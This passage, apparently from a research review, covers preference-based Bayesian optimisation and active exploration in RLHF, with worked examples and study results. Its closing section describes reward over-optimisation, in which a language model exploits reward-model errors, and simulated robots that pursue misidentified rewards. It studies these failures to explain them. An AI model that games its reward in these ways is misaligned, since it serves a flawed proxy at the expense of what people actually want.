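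On the pendulum, one of the starting settings failed in the run with crash reports but worked in the run without them. A single failure makes a setting lose to every success, and the model treats those losses as separate evidence, so a good setting that fails once by chance may never get another try.

### Answers that get harder to give

As a search closes in on the best option, the questions get harder to answer. Suppose the noise on each difference has variance 1 and the person answers the same question repeatedly. If the two options differ in value by 1, the majority of three answers is right about 93% of the time. If they differ by 0.5, it takes about 16 answers to reach 95%. If they differ by 0.1, it takes over 400, and the person gains at most 0.1 by answering them.

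Liu and colleagues saw some of this on the treadmill, where wearers picked the tuned setting less often the more closely a random setting resembled it.

An interface can let people say that two options are equally good, but researchers disagree about what the system should do with that answer. In the exoskeleton study, researchers counted it as one vote for each option. These votes pull the two estimated values together, as they should. The researchers say the votes leave the estimates unchanged, but that is exactly true only if the estimates were already equal. Ou and colleagues, who compared interfaces for tuning news summaries and photos, discarded these answers because EUBO has no model of indifference. That wastes the person's effort, since a tie is evidence that the two options' values are close.

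Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, build the tie into the logistic model using the just noticeable difference $\delta$. The probability that the person picks $r$ over $c$ is

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\delta - (f(r) - f(c))}},$$

and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With $\delta = 1$, the person presses that button 46% of the time when the two values are identical and 10% of the time when they differ by 3. In simulations, adding the button consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

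"I don't know" means that the person has no settled preference, which is different from finding the options "about equal". Ou and colleagues offered "I don't know" in all six of their interfaces. In the text task, people chose it significantly more often when they had to rank the summaries without ties, so some of them were probably using it to report a tie. A system that gives people no way to report ties could therefore misread them if it treats every "I don't know" as a sign of confusion.

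### Tired people and changing goals

Fatigue limits how many questions people will accept, and it also affects when they can answer well. Liu and colleagues gave their wearers a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and kept each day under two hours. The usual model assumes that answers are equally noisy from the first question to the last. If people get less reliable as they tire, their worst answers come at the end, when the options are most alike and accurate answers matter most. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Ou and colleagues measured whether this happened.

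Waiting for a question can be as tiresome as answering it. Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people teach a robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the delay.

That system also reduced the number of questions by first asking each person to steer the robot through the task once. In simulations, one demonstration followed by 10 questions taught the system as much as 20 to 35 questions alone. Demonstrations are worth asking for only if the person can do the task reasonably well. On the simulated robot arm, which is hard to steer well, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one, and many of the real participants also struggled with the controls.

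A change of goal is a more serious problem than fatigue, because asking fewer questions doesn't solve it. Preferential Bayesian optimisation assumes one fixed valuation function, but Ou and colleagues warn that people may change their objective partway through a search. For example, an artist looking for a shiny surface might stop wanting one after seeing an unexpectedly good matte one. Their study didn't measure how often such changes happen.

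The standard model gives an old answer as much weight as a new one. If the artist picks a shiny material over a matte one ten times and then changes his mind, he has to pick the matte one ten times before the model rates the two equally. The system will probably never ask him that many more times, because after ten consistent answers it has little reason to repeat the question.

One remedy is to give older answers less weight, though this discards good information if the person hasn't changed. Another is to repeat an early question now and then to check whether the answer has changed. Researchers have also developed models in which values drift over time. Bıyık and colleagues say that their way of choosing questions is compatible with earlier work on changing reward functions, and Stenger and colleagues include time-varying problems in their review of robot tuning. These models require an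 assumption about how quickly people change, and a few dozen choices provide little evidence of that.

### When to stop asking

Most of these studies stopped after a fixed number of trials. Ou and colleagues let people press "I'm satisfied" at any time after the first few rounds, up to a limit of 20. According to their fitted model, people using the interface that combined ranking with rating typically stopped after about seven rounds for a news summary and nine for a photo, far below the 50 questions often allowed for a search. But participants received a fixed payment for finishing, so they had a reason to stop early.

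The person knows how tired they are and how much they like the current option, but not what they have yet to see. A stopping rule can use the model's estimate of that. Bıyık and colleagues give each query $Q$ a cost $c(Q)$, such as the time it takes to answer, and subtract it from the information gain. The system asks the query with the highest result, and stops when

$$\max_Q\,\big[IG(Q) - c(Q)\big] < 0.$$

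They prove that a system that chooses questions by information gain should stop exactly when every remaining question costs more than its information is worth. For a fixed list of further questions, the answers may overlap, so together they provide at most the sum of the information each would provide alone. If each question costs more than it is worth, so does the whole list.

The argument is weaker when later questions depend on earlier answers. One answer can make another question much more informative, for example by showing which of several sliders matters. Bıyık and colleagues note that information gain lacks adaptive submodularity, the mathematical property that would prevent this, so the rule may sometimes end the questions too soon.

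They tested the method on simulated people in four robot tasks, and it stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The cost in these tests was lower for pairs that differed mainly in one feature, which should be easier to interpret. The cost didn't represent time or fatigue, and they had tuned its overall level on another set of simulated people.

This rule also requires someone to decide how many minutes a bit of information is worth. For a search, the knowledge gradient, which is the expected rise in the value of the recommendation, is a more natural measure. The system would stop when no question is expected to raise that value enough to justify the time it takes to answer.

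A system that looks only one question ahead can stop too early. Take the example with the incumbent worth 1.0 and option B, whose estimate is 0.2 and uncertainty 1.0. With noise of variance 1 on the difference, one comparison has a knowledge gradient of 0.012, so the system stops if a question costs 0.02. But asking the same question twice is worth 0.062, for a cost of at most 0.04. A single win for B barely justifies switching to it, but two wins, which have a probability of 15%, raise its estimate to 1.42. A better stopping rule would consider at least a few questions together.

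The right time to stop also depends on how long the person will use the result. Suppose the options are exoskeleton settings, the wearer can try B on one walk, and the only downside is a worse walk. A walk with B is on average 0.8 worse than one with the incumbent. If the system plans to ask only one question, the gain is 0.012 per later walk, which makes up for the trial after about 70 walks. If it plans to ask again whenever B wins, the gain is 0.062 per later walk, which makes up for the trial after about 13. A patient who will wear the exoskeleton every day should accept many more unpleasant trials than a visitor trying it for an afternoon.

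All of these rules depend on the model's uncertainty being right. An overconfident system would underestimate the gain from another question and could stop at the slider's lower peak.

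## Spaces too large to explore with a few dozen questions

On the single slider, one lucky question was enough to find the better peak. Such luck becomes much less likely as the number of sliders grows. Suppose a person can tell apart five levels of each slider. Two sliders then divide the space into 25 regions, four into 625, and six into 15,625. Fifty questions with two options each can cover at most 100 regions.

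| Sliders | Regions | Largest share that 100 options can reach | Pairs of regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100% | 300 |
| 4 | 625 | 16% | 195,000 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.6% | 122 million |

The kernel uses each answer to update the estimates for nearby options, but this also helps less with more sliders. Five levels correspond roughly to a length scale of 0.2. At that length scale, the options whose values have a correlation of at least 0.5 with a given option's value fill at most 17% of the space with two sliders, 1.5% with four and 0.09% with six.

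After 50 questions about six sliders, nearly every region therefore still has its initial estimate and uncertainty. Suppose the incumbent is two standard deviations better than the average option, and treat the regions' values as independent. Each unseen region then has a 2.3% chance of being better than the incumbent. On average, fewer than one of 25 regions would be better, but about 355 of 15,625 would be. There are better options for an exploring rule to find, but the model doesn't indicate which regions they are in, and 50 random probes would find about one. Expected improvement had this problem in the 2007 simulations with six sliders.

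Computing time can grow just as fast. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) introduced CoSpar, which keeps an estimate for every gait on a grid. The paper anticipated that larger sets of parameters would need other techniques. With ten levels for each of six parameters, the grid would contain a million gaits.

### Searching one line or plane at a time

One remedy is to let the person do some of the searching. In 2017 Yuki Koyama and colleagues introduced sequential line search, which gives the person a single slider however many parameters the design has. One end is the incumbent, $x^+$, and the other is the option with the highest expected improvement, $x^{EI}$. The slider moves through every mixture of the two:

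$$(1-t)\,x^+ + t\,x^{EI}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The person stops at the point they like best, and the system records that it beat both ends. Koyama, Sato and Goto (2020), in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization*, extend the line to a plane:

1. Place the incumbent at the centre of a diamond and $x^{EI}$ at one corner.
2. Choose the other diagonal, at right angles to the first, to make the average expected improvement over 25 points of the diamond as high as possible.
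3. Show 25 pictures from the diamond in a grid. When the person clicks one, zoom in on it, so that the next grid covers a quarter of the area.
4. After four clicks, record that the final picture beat the centre and the four corners.

In one demonstration, a user adjusted 12 colour parameters of a photo using four planes. The researchers also used seven planes to create a body shape with ten parameters from a novel's description of a character. Four planes means 16 clicks and up to 400 pictures, so comparing four planes with 50 questions understates the user's effort.

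In simulations, searching planes took fewer rounds than searching lines, but each plane counted as one round even though it is more work for the person than a line. One of the two test functions had a single peak and the other a curved ridge, so the simulations provide little evidence about escaping from a lower peak.

The person can choose only from the current plane, which almost never contains the best option, so the search has to approach that option in stages. The search keeps exploring at one corner of each diamond, but if a distant peak lies off the current plane, the person can't choose it until a later round.

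People can't browse walking gaits with a slider as they can pictures, so Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, have the system search the line. Their method, LineCoSpar, draws a line in a random direction through the gait with the highest estimated value. It uses Thompson sampling to pick a gait from that line or from those already tried, and the wearer compares it with the previous gait. With ten points on each line, the model covers at most 68 gaits on the thirtieth trial instead of a million.

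Six people who had never used an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits defined by six parameters. They could suggest a change, such as longer steps, and the system recorded the suggested gait as better than the one they had just tried. Afterwards each person compared the gait the system recommended with four random ones. They preferred the recommended gait in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four people preferred it every time, one preferred it three times and one only once.

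That is a good result for so few trials, though random gaits are a weak baseline. In simulations with random functions, about 20 trials were enough to find good options. However, the formula printed for those functions describes a flat slope, which has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck.

LineCoSpar explores in random directions, and a random direction is unlikely to lead to a distant good region. It works best when preferences have a simple structure, for example when people who like short steps also like quick ones.

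### Asking for a whole direction

Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues (2020), in *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, also ask for the best point on a line, but their line crosses the whole space and doesn't have to pass through the incumbent. They treat the answer as a win over every other point on the line. If $q(\beta)$ is the probability that the person would prefer point $\beta$ to the one they picked, the likelihood of the answer is

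$$\exp\left(-\int_0^1 q(\beta)\,d\beta\right).$$

The integral lies between 0 and 1, so one such answer can change the relative odds of two valuation functions by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7, even though the researchers describe the answer as equivalent to infinitely many comparisons. This limit seems sensible, because the person has made only one noisy judgement.

The tests of this method used functions with 2, 6, 10 and 20 parameters, with 100 queries each. Every version, even one that used random directions, clearly beat the pairwise method of González and colleagues. On the first three functions, the best version changed one parameter at a time in rotation. With 20 parameters, expected improvement did better because it could change several parameters together. These tests count an answer about a whole line as one query, the same as a choice between two options.

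In a small user study, two materials scientists, a non-expert and a program that answered at random each positioned a camphor molecule on a copper surface, using three angles and three distances. After 24 queries, a simulation found the stable arrangement nearest to each final choice. Lower energy means greater stability. The scientists' choices led to energies of −1.01 to −1.03 electronvolts, the non-expert's to about −0.77, and the program's to between −0.64 and −0.96. Both scientists already knew the answer, so the study shows that the method can extract an expert's knowledge, but not that it can help someone discover what they want.

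Participants adjusted only one parameter at a time. Mikkola and colleagues warn that changing several at once makes a query harder to answer. But adjusting one at a time would bring back the artist's original problem, in which fixing the darkness spoils the shininess. Queries like these also require something a person can adjust and judge continuously, which rules out most physical trials.

### Staying near the incumbent

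*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* keeps ordinary comparisons but gives up most distant exploration. It adapts three methods from numerical optimisation.

TuRPBO searches only inside a trust region, a box around the incumbent whose sides initially span about 0.8 of each slider's range. With six sliders, the sides double after new options win six times in a row and halve after they lose six times in a row. Each halving divides the volume by 64. If the sides shrink below about 0.008 of the range, the search restarts around a new incumbent. That takes seven halvings, or at least 42 losses, so with a budget of 50 questions the restart would come too late to help much.

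GIPBO climbs the slope of the estimated valuation function. It asks as many questions as there are sliders to estimate the slope at the current point, then takes a step uphill. PrefSQP also estimates the curvature, which indicates how far to go before the slope levels off. If $g$ is the slope and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, its step is in the direction

$$p = -H^{-1}g.$$

With six sliders, PrefSQP can take only seven or eight steps in 50 questions. It also estimates the slope from options within 0.05 of the current one. Someone who can distinguish only five levels of each slider couldn't answer most of those comparisons.

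The tests used simulated functions with 8 to 96 parameters and tried between 82 and 962 options. Local search did best on functions with many parameters and a short length scale. On very smooth functions, it could get trapped on a poor peak and do worse than global search.

This pattern makes sense because with a long length scale, each answer provides information about much of the space, so a global search can find the best region, and giving up that search hurts the result. With a short length scale and many sliders, a global search probably won't find that region anyway.

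The researchers also tuned a 33-parameter controller for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and a 102-parameter controller for Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. Each search began from the best of several random controllers. The table gives average scores over ten runs, where higher is better.

| Method | Hopper, best | Hopper, total | Walker2D, best | Walker2D, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
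| Random | 360 | 4,888 | 113 | −6,580 |
| EUBO | 629 | 7,324 | 122 | −6,975 |
| TuRPBO | 768 | 91,796 | 275 | 37,517 |
| PrefSQP | 427 | 81,884 | 202 | 31,895 |

On Hopper, PrefSQP's total was 11 times EUBO's, although the best controller it found was worse. Scores varied a lot between runs, so the order of the best scores is uncertain, but the gap in the totals is large. PrefSQP would therefore suit someone who has to walk in every setting better than it would suit an artist who cares only about the final material. TuRPBO had the highest average total and the highest average best score, perhaps because its trust region starts wide.

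These results depend on a good starting point. When the searches began from two random controllers, the slope-climbing methods found worse controllers than random search did, and TuRPBO did no better than random search on Hopper. Finding the better start on Hopper took 165 random trials, far more than most people would accept.

The slider with two peaks shows how a poor start can trap a local search. A trust region of width 0.8 centred on the lower peak at 0.30 reaches only to 0.70, but the settings that beat 0.30 begin at about 0.74. The person would reject every alternative in the region, so the region would shrink and its edge would move further from the better peak. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches, using a global search to find a promising region and a local search to refine it.

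### Starting from what other people like

Other people's preferences can also provide a good starting point. The simplest way to use them is to set the mean of the Gaussian process prior to the average valuation function of earlier users, instead of 0 everywhere, and to set the covariance according to how much those users differed. The system then starts a new person with options that most earlier users liked, and explores mainly where those users disagreed. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) combines the gallery of Koyama and colleagues with earlier preference data.

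A system can also get this experience from simulated people. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (Liao, Belo and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the height and width of the keys on a virtual-reality keyboard. The system measured typing speed and accuracy instead of asking for choices, so the study is only indirect evidence about preferences.

They began with standard formulas for how long a finger takes to reach a key and how often it misses. They fitted these to five people, then varied the parameters to create many simulated typists. They trained a neural network on these typists to replace the acquisition function. The network's inputs include the Gaussian process's estimates and uncertainties and the share of the budget already used, so it can learn when to stop exploring.

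Twelve people then typed ten sentences with each of three methods. The trained rule did better than one of the other methods on the second sentence and better than both on the third. By about the sixth sentence, all three performed similarly. A keyboard with two parameters leaves little to explore, so the benefit could be larger with six parameters, but the study didn't test that.

One competing method learned from each participant in turn. Its average score was 0.37 for the first three people and about 0.6 for the other nine, while the trained rule averaged 0.54 for its first three. One early participant told the researchers, "I felt the keyboard randomly changes dimensions." A method that learns from real users still has to explore, and much of the resulting poor performance falls on the first users.

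*PABBO* (2025) trains a neural network specifically for choices. The network uses the record of past comparisons to score possible pairs directly, without fitting a Gaussian process to each new person. According to *Topic Modelling Black Box Optimization* (2025), the network is trained in advance on a range of optimisation problems. It learns partly from rewards for finding good options and partly by predicting choices held back from the record.

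PABBO is several orders of magnitude faster than Gaussian process methods and often finds better options, even on problems left out of its training. Its speed could eliminate the several-second wait before each EUBO question. But it would need fewer questions only if the new person's valuation function resembled those in the training problems.

### The person with unusual tastes

Suppose earlier users valued option A above option B by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between users. A prior based on them gives a new person only a 0.04% chance of preferring B, so the system has little reason to ask which one they prefer.

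Suppose this person actually values B above A by 1. With noise of variance 1 on the difference, they would pick B 84% of the time. They would have to pick B 14 more times than A before the most probable difference reached zero, which would take about 20 questions. If the prior's standard deviation were 1, a lead of two picks would be enough. A system that has seen only a few earlier users should therefore assume that people vary more than those users did.

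Tucker and colleagues found someone like this among their six participants. They fitted a formula for comfortable walking to the choices of five participants at a time and tested it on the sixth. It predicted only 12.5% of participant 5's choices, compared with between 62.5% and 100% for each of the others. Participant 5 liked gaits that kept the body's weight more steadily over the feet, while most of the others preferred more dynamic ones. A prior based on the others would have started the search in the wrong place. LineCoSpar used nobody else's data, and participant 5 preferred the gait it recommended to all four random gaits.

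Liao and colleagues' system checks for unusual users. It calculates how surprising each result would be for a simulated typist, as a p-value, and averages these over the session. If the average, $\bar p$, is below 0.1, it gives ordinary expected improvement a weight of

$$\lambda = \frac{0.1 - \bar p}{0.1},$$

and the trained rule gets the rest. Even the participants who best matched the simulated typists had weights of about 0.3 to 0.5, which means average p-values of 0.05 to 0.07. A typical simulated typist would average about 0.5, so the simulated population was probably much less varied than real people.

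The check also starts only with the fourth sentence, so it doesn't protect an unusual person during the first three. With choices it would probably have to start later, because any single surprising choice could be a mistake.

A system that combines a prior based on other people with local search is most likely to miss what someone likes when their preferences are unusual. The prior starts the search near what others like, and the search may never leave that region. A few early comparisons between the different types of option that people favour would reduce this risk. Someone like participant 5 could compare a steady gait with a dynamic one at the start, which would take only a question or two.

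## The same trade-off when language models are trained on human preferences

A chatbot prompt has far more possible answers than six sliders have settings, and the systems that explore those answers use tens of thousands of comparisons instead of 50. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the one they prefer. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Further training then adjusts the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

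Most parts of the artist's search have a counterpart:

| Artist's search | Language model training |
|---|---|
| A material | A response $y$ to a prompt $x$ |
| The valuation function $f$ | The reward $r(x, y)$, which the reward model estimates |
| Two materials to compare | Two responses to the same prompt |
| A Gaussian process | A neural network, sometimes with estimates of its uncertainty |
| The recommended material | The trained language model |

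The reward model normally uses the logistic model of choice. The last row of the table is the biggest change. The artist needs one material, but a language model has to answer prompts that never came up in training. It usually trains to maximise

$$E[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original one. The best solution is

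$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so a small $\beta$ lets the new model move a long way.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses 200,000 different training prompts with one question about each, so there is also no incumbent to refine. The system's predictions for a new prompt rely on answers about other prompts. The system also can't score every possible response. The language model first writes a set of candidates, such as 16, and the acquisition function picks two of them, so a kind of response that the language model never writes can't be chosen.

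### Uncertainty without a Gaussian process

An exact Gaussian process is impractical at this scale. Two hundred thousand comparisons can involve 400,000 responses, and the matrix of kernel values between them would fill about 1.3 terabytes. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of options, so each update would take 64 billion times as much computation as one for the artist's 100 materials. Someone would also have to choose a kernel, which sets how strongly the values of any two pieces of text are correlated, and this is much harder for text than for sliders.

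A neural network learns which inputs to treat as similar, but an ordinary reward model gives a single score with no estimate of its uncertainty. According to *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), computing a full posterior distribution over rewards is intractable for nearly all reward models of this size. Researchers therefore use substitutes that need less computation.

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of networks whose disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) train ten small networks that take as input the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response. Each network starts from different random weights, and training penalises moving away from those weights, so the networks keep disagreeing where the choices provide little guidance. Asghari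 and colleagues later used an ensemble of 100 networks, which still added less than 5% to the reward model's nine billion parameters.

Another substitute is to be uncertain only about the network's last layer. If $\phi$ is the vector of features entering that layer and $w$ its weights, the reward is $w^\top \phi$. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply the Laplace approximation to $w$ alone, which has about 512 entries. With $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the uncertainty about the difference between two responses is then

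$$s_\Delta^2 = (\phi - \phi')^\top H^{-1} (\phi - \phi').$$

This is close to the artist's model, because a linear layer with uncertain weights is a Gaussian process whose kernel compares feature vectors. It represents uncertainty about how much each feature matters, but not about whether the network has learned the right features.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep some uncertainty about every layer. They write all the network's weights as

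$$\theta = A z + \theta_*,$$

where $\theta_*$ is a starting point, $A$ is a fixed matrix and $z$ has only 200 entries. For a network with 5,000 weights, this shrinks the covariance matrix from 25 million entries to 40,000. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, updates $z$ after each answer without going back over earlier ones.

On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, this method predicted choices at least as well overall as four other methods, and ran about five times as fast as an ensemble. But when Zhou and Biyik used the reward models to train controllers, the controllers performed similarly across all the active methods. They didn't test the method on language models, and they say it is unclear whether it would work for reward models of that size.

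In the artist's Gaussian process, uncertainty automatically returns to its starting value far from the data, but none of these substitutes has this property. Ten networks that use the same internal representation may make similar predictions even about a response unlike any in their training data.

### Double Thompson sampling

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared several ways of using an ensemble to choose pairs. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate responses. Double Thompson sampling then works as follows:

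1. Pick one of the ten networks at random and take the response it scores highest.
2. Pick a network at random again and take the response that it scores highest.
3. If the two responses are the same, repeat step 2. After 30 failed attempts, pick the second response at random.

Both responses therefore usually have some chance of being the best. With ten networks, at most ten of the 100 candidates can have such a chance.

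The main alternative, infomax, shows the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across the networks:

$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_z\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x, z)\big],$$

where $z$ is the network. This is the pure exploration rule of González and colleagues applied to text, and for fairly even pairs it is nearly the same as maximising information gain. A third rule used a single reward model and favoured responses with high scores, which is close to pure exploitation. The baseline was passive exploration, which shows two responses that the language model happens to write.

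Double Thompson sampling did best, matching passive exploration's performance after 30,000 comparisons with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining its estimates of responses that earlier choices indicated were probably poor. These results come entirely from simulation, in which a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro made the choices. The language model itself never changed. The system wrote 100 responses to each test prompt and kept the one with the highest score.

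Cercola and colleagues adapted a rule from preferential Bayesian optimisation. They choose the first response by a Thompson draw and score each possible opponent $y'$ by

$$J(y') = \alpha\, z_{\text{win}}(y') + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{var}}(y').$$

Here $z_{\text{win}}$ and $z_{\text{var}}$ are standardised measures of how strong the opponent is and how uncertain its chance of winning is, respectively. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives exploitation, and setting it to 0 gives exploration.

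Cercola and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another reward model making the choices. After 1,400 comparisons, the best version predicted 59.7% of new choices, against 56.1% for passive exploration. The balance between exploration and exploitation hardly mattered, since $\alpha = 0$ gave 59.6% and $\alpha = 1$ gave 59.3%. After 3,500 comparisons, $\alpha = 1$ reached 63.5% and passive exploration 54.9%. They suggest that exploration becomes less useful as the reward model becomes more certain. That is plausible, but the 3,500-comparison test was a single run, and passive exploration did worse in it despite having more data, so much of the difference could be noise. They measured only the reward model's accuracy, not whether a language model trained with it improved.

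### A bonus for unfamiliar responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. The formula for the best $\pi$ implies that the reward equals $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, so the language model can learn directly from choices. In the online version, the language model keeps generating new pairs of responses as it trains.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that online DPO can fail when the original model almost never writes the best response. In an example with only two possible responses, online DPO may miss the better one for at least $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is 6 rounds when $\beta = 0.05$, about 260 when $\beta = 0.02$, and about 134,000 when $\beta = 0.01$. The problem is therefore severe only when $\beta$ is small, which is also when the new model can move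 furthest from the original.

Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the quantity that DPO minimises:

$$\sum_i \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-m_i}\big) + \alpha \sum_i \ln \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i), \qquad m_i = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x_i)}.$$

In each pair, $y_i^+$ is the response the person picked and $y_i^-$ is the one they rejected. The first sum is ordinary DPO. In the second, $\tilde y_i$ is a response from the original model, so the extra term lowers the probability of typical responses and leaves more for unusual ones. Like the upper confidence bound, the method favors unfamiliar options, but it does so without estimating uncertainty.

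Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs doesn't grow exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks. Their bound is still far from practical because it grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. A range of 5 multiplies the bound by at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

In their experiment with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, XPO scored 27.2 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 24.9 for DPO, and 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3. They warn that changing only the random seed can shift such scores by 3 or 4 points, so neither gain is convincing.

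Later work raised doubts about this family of methods. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that the theoretical bonus behind two similar methods does not change the trained model under the usual KL penalty. The bonus XPO uses in practice does encourage unfamiliar responses, but the benefit was small. In comparisons with the original model, XPO won 79.7% and DPO won 78.4% on one language model, while on another XPO won 72.4% and DPO won 73.1%.

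Li and colleagues' bonuses did slightly better, with up to 81.0% and 75.0%. They helped most on mathematics problems that the original model rarely solved. On AIME 2025, a competition for school students, the trained model found a correct answer within 16 attempts on up to 29.5% of problems, compared with 23.2% for DPO. This fits the theory, which predicts a benefit when good responses are rare. But a program checked those answers, so the result isn't evidence about human taste.

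### Does choosing the pair save labels?

Asghari and colleagues report the largest reduction in the number of choices needed. Their baseline, offline RLHF, collects every choice using responses from the original language model before training the reward model and the language model. Their method updates both models after every 64 choices and uses infomax to pick one pair from 16 candidates. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched offline RLHF with 200,000.

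Part of this tenfold saving comes from updating the language model as choices come in, since online training did much better than offline training even with random pairs. The researchers project a thousandfold saving at one million choices, but that requires extending the offline curve to a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as they tested. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the person, both making the training choices and judging the results.

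Infomax worked surprisingly well, given that it had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. This may be because the language model now improves during the search. Most of its candidate responses are therefore good, so a rule that only explores can't waste many questions on bad ones. BALD probably did no harm in Kobalczyk and colleagues' experiments for the same reason.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that a different kind of pair worked best. They collected candidate responses from 30 language models and looked for pairs with a large difference in quality. One of their rules picks the pair that maximises

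$$\big[r(x,y) + \kappa\, s(x,y)\big] - \big[r(x,y') - \kappa\, s(x,y')\big],$$

the largest difference that is still plausible given the uncertainties. Another takes the best response under one random draw from the ensemble and the worst under a second. These rules matched or beat earlier ways of building a dataset with as little as one sixth of the labels. They also did better than infomax and double Thompson sampling.

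This seems to contradict the argument that a predictable answer is worthless. The explanation is probably that the labels both inform the reward model and give the language model examples to imitate or avoid. A pair with one excellent and one terrible response may teach the reward model little but still be a good example. If that is the main benefit, though, people may not need to label such pairs. One of the baselines pairs a response from a large language model with one from a small model and assumes that the large model's response is better, which requires no labels. Melikidze and colleagues found that this worked well only with DPO.

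*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no saving from choosing pairs actively. The researchers trained four language models with up to seven billion parameters using online DPO, with other models as judges. Their active rule selects the prompts on which the language model's responses vary most, and then the pairs of responses with the largest estimated difference in reward. Models trained this way won no more often than models trained on random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. They suggest that a modern language model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to teach it well.

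This result applies to a fairly weak form of exploration. A language model's responses to "write a poem" will always vary a lot, even if the system knows exactly which poems people like, so the rule doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward. Asghari and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues both used ensembles to estimate that uncertainty. The rule also relied on differences among responses from one language model, which are probably smaller than differences among responses from 30. Together, the results suggest that exploration can save many labels, but only with a usable estimate of uncertainty about the reward. No study here compared all these rules using choices made by real people.

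### Training towards the reward model's errors

The advice of Brochu and colleagues to model only the region around the peak works for the artist because he looks at each material before anything depends on it. If the model overrates an unfamiliar material, the system shows it to him and he rejects it. The model then lowers its estimate, so the error takes only one question to correct.

A language model may train for thousands of steps without anyone checking its new responses. If the reward model overrates some unusual kind of response, training makes the language model produce that kind more often, and no new human judgements correct the error. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

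A small example shows how it happens. Suppose the true values of a language model's responses follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right about all but one response in 1,000. Those exceptions have a true value of −2, but the reward model gives them a score of 6. On random pairs, it would still predict 99.8% of an error-free person's choices. The table shows what happens if the system writes several responses and keeps the one with the highest score:

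| Responses written | Average score of the one kept | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.84 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 4.99 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 6.00 | −2.00 |

The score keeps rising, but the true value peaks and then falls below where it started. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured curves of this shape in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the large model's score approximately followed

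$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

when the system kept the best of several responses, and

$$R(d) = d\,(a' - b' \ln d)$$

under reinforcement learning, where $a$, $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ are fitted constants. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

The KL penalty gives only limited protection against overrated responses. Suppose the original model writes an overrated response once in a million times, and its score is 1.5 higher than every other response's. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies its odds by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, so the trained model writes it 77% of the time.

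Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show the same failure in simulated robots. They trained reward models on over 50,000 comparisons per task, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
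|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon moved towards the mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of bringing it closer to the mouth. The two are the same until the spoon reaches the mouth, but after that the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the patient's head. More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped, but a few that showed a spoon behind someone's head might have.

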